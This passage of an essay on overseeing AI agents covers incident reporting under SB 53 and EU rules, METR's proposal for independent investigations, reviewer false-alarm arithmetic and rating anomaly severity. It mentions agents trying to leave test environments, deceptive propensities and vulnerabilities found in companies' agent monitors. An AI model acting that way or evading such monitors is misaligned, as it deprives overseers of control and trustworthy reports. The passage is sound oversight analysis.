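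The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say when staff first noticed something similar. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that the public may not be able to see companies' reports. The state's first annual report on the incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

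The European reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has none to report. A short deadline cannot fix that and might discourage companies from looking.

METR documented 44 incidents at major developers in a May 2026 report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that July that AI companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst. The researchers would ask whether training had rewarded the behavior, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. To answer, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, which could take months.

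The first such investigation was much smaller. According to the investigators' account, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at what the agents did between July 7 and 13. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so they could help explain the agents' reasoning but not why staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they wrote that, apart from cases they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but objected to OpenAI's terms, and wanted the kind of access that US crash investigators have. That comparison seems right for the most serious cases, because crash investigators study the decisions of the people involved as well as the machine.

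### What false alarms cost

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flags a year, five of which involve a real fault. A good reviewer escalates 90 percent of the real faults and wrongly escalates 5 percent of the harmless flags. A second reviewer, equally good and working independently, checks every escalated flag.

| Stage | Real faults | False alarms | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All flags | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
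| After the first reviewer | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| After the second reviewer | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |

With one reviewer, the decision-maker sees about 11 false alarms for every real fault. A second reviewer removes nearly all the false alarms but roughly doubles the number of missed faults, from one every two years to almost one a year. In practice the second reviewer would help less, because two people are likely to misjudge the same cases.

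If a first look takes 15 minutes and a full investigation takes 16 hours, the version with one reviewer requires about 1,120 hours a year, or 250 hours for each real fault. At $100 an hour, that is $25,000 per fault, which would be cheap for a trading firm that could lose $460 million in a morning but a waste of money for a company whose worst fault is a badly worded email.

The 90 percent figure is probably too optimistic. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained it, but 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. Real faults are even rarer among the flags in the example.

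*Alarm fatigue*, in which people stop responding because so many alarms are false, makes this worse. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85 to 99 percent of medical device alarms required no action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death. Fatigue did not cause all of these events, since staff had also set some alarms wrongly or could not hear them. Michigan's nurses had similar complaints about sepsis alerts, and a company that sends every oddity to a senior manager can expect the same reaction.

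Sending reviewers fewer flags, for instance by combining duplicate reports, works better than asking them to pay more attention, which rarely solves the problem. A company can also plant known faults among the real flags and count how many its reviewers catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. AI monitors can do some of the sorting, but they need testing too. According to METR, three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 each found new vulnerabilities in the companies' systems for monitoring their own agents.

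False alarms often do more harm by causing delays than by taking up reviewers' time. If each of the 50 false alarms stopped a system for two days, and none overlapped, the system would be out of service for 100 days a year. Much of the harm would fall on users, and managers would soon start granting exceptions. Only the most severe anomalies should therefore stop a system automatically. For the rest, the company can restrict what the system does or check more of its work while it investigates.

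### Whether raters can judge severity without knowing what a system can do

A reasonable objection to hiding the scores is that the harm an anomaly could do depends on the system's abilities. An agent's attempt to leave its test environment is an emergency if the agent can break into a well-defended network, but poses little danger if it can barely write a working program. Raters who don't know the agent's abilities would treat both cases alike.

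A system's capability is a reason to rate an anomaly as more severe, because a fault in a more capable system could do more harm. But raters may also take capability as a reason to trust the system, on the theory that one this good is unlikely to have a serious fault. To judge the possible harm, they should know what the system can access, how many decisions it makes and what it could do if it misbehaved. They do not need to know its accuracy, its profits or how much users like it.

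A system's abilities also differ from its tendencies. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at AISI, uses the word *propensity* for what a model will try to do. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code likewise lists capabilities, such as hacking, separately from propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. An anomaly is mostly evidence about propensity. A high score on a hacking test doesn't change that evidence, but it does make a harmful propensity more dangerous.

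Even when good performance makes a fault less likely, the greater harm a strong system could do can outweigh the lower probability. Suppose an anomaly implies a 24 percent chance of a serious fault in a weak system and a 13 percent chance in a strong one, as in the earlier example, but the strong system could do five times as much damage. If we set the weak system's possible damage at 1, the expected harm is 0.24 for the weak system and 0.65 for the strong one. The strong system therefore deserves more urgent investigation, although it is less likely to be faulty.

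The separation will never be perfect. Anyone who learns that a model can break into a hardened network will guess that it is one of the best available, and a programming test measures both how useful a model is and what damage it could do. A company can limit the problem by having a specialist use the results to describe plainly the worst the system could do. A rater might then read that the claims system can pay out up to $20,000 without approval and handles 1,300 claims a day. From this the rater can judge how much invented evidence could cost, without learning that the system agrees with the adjusters 97 percent of the time.
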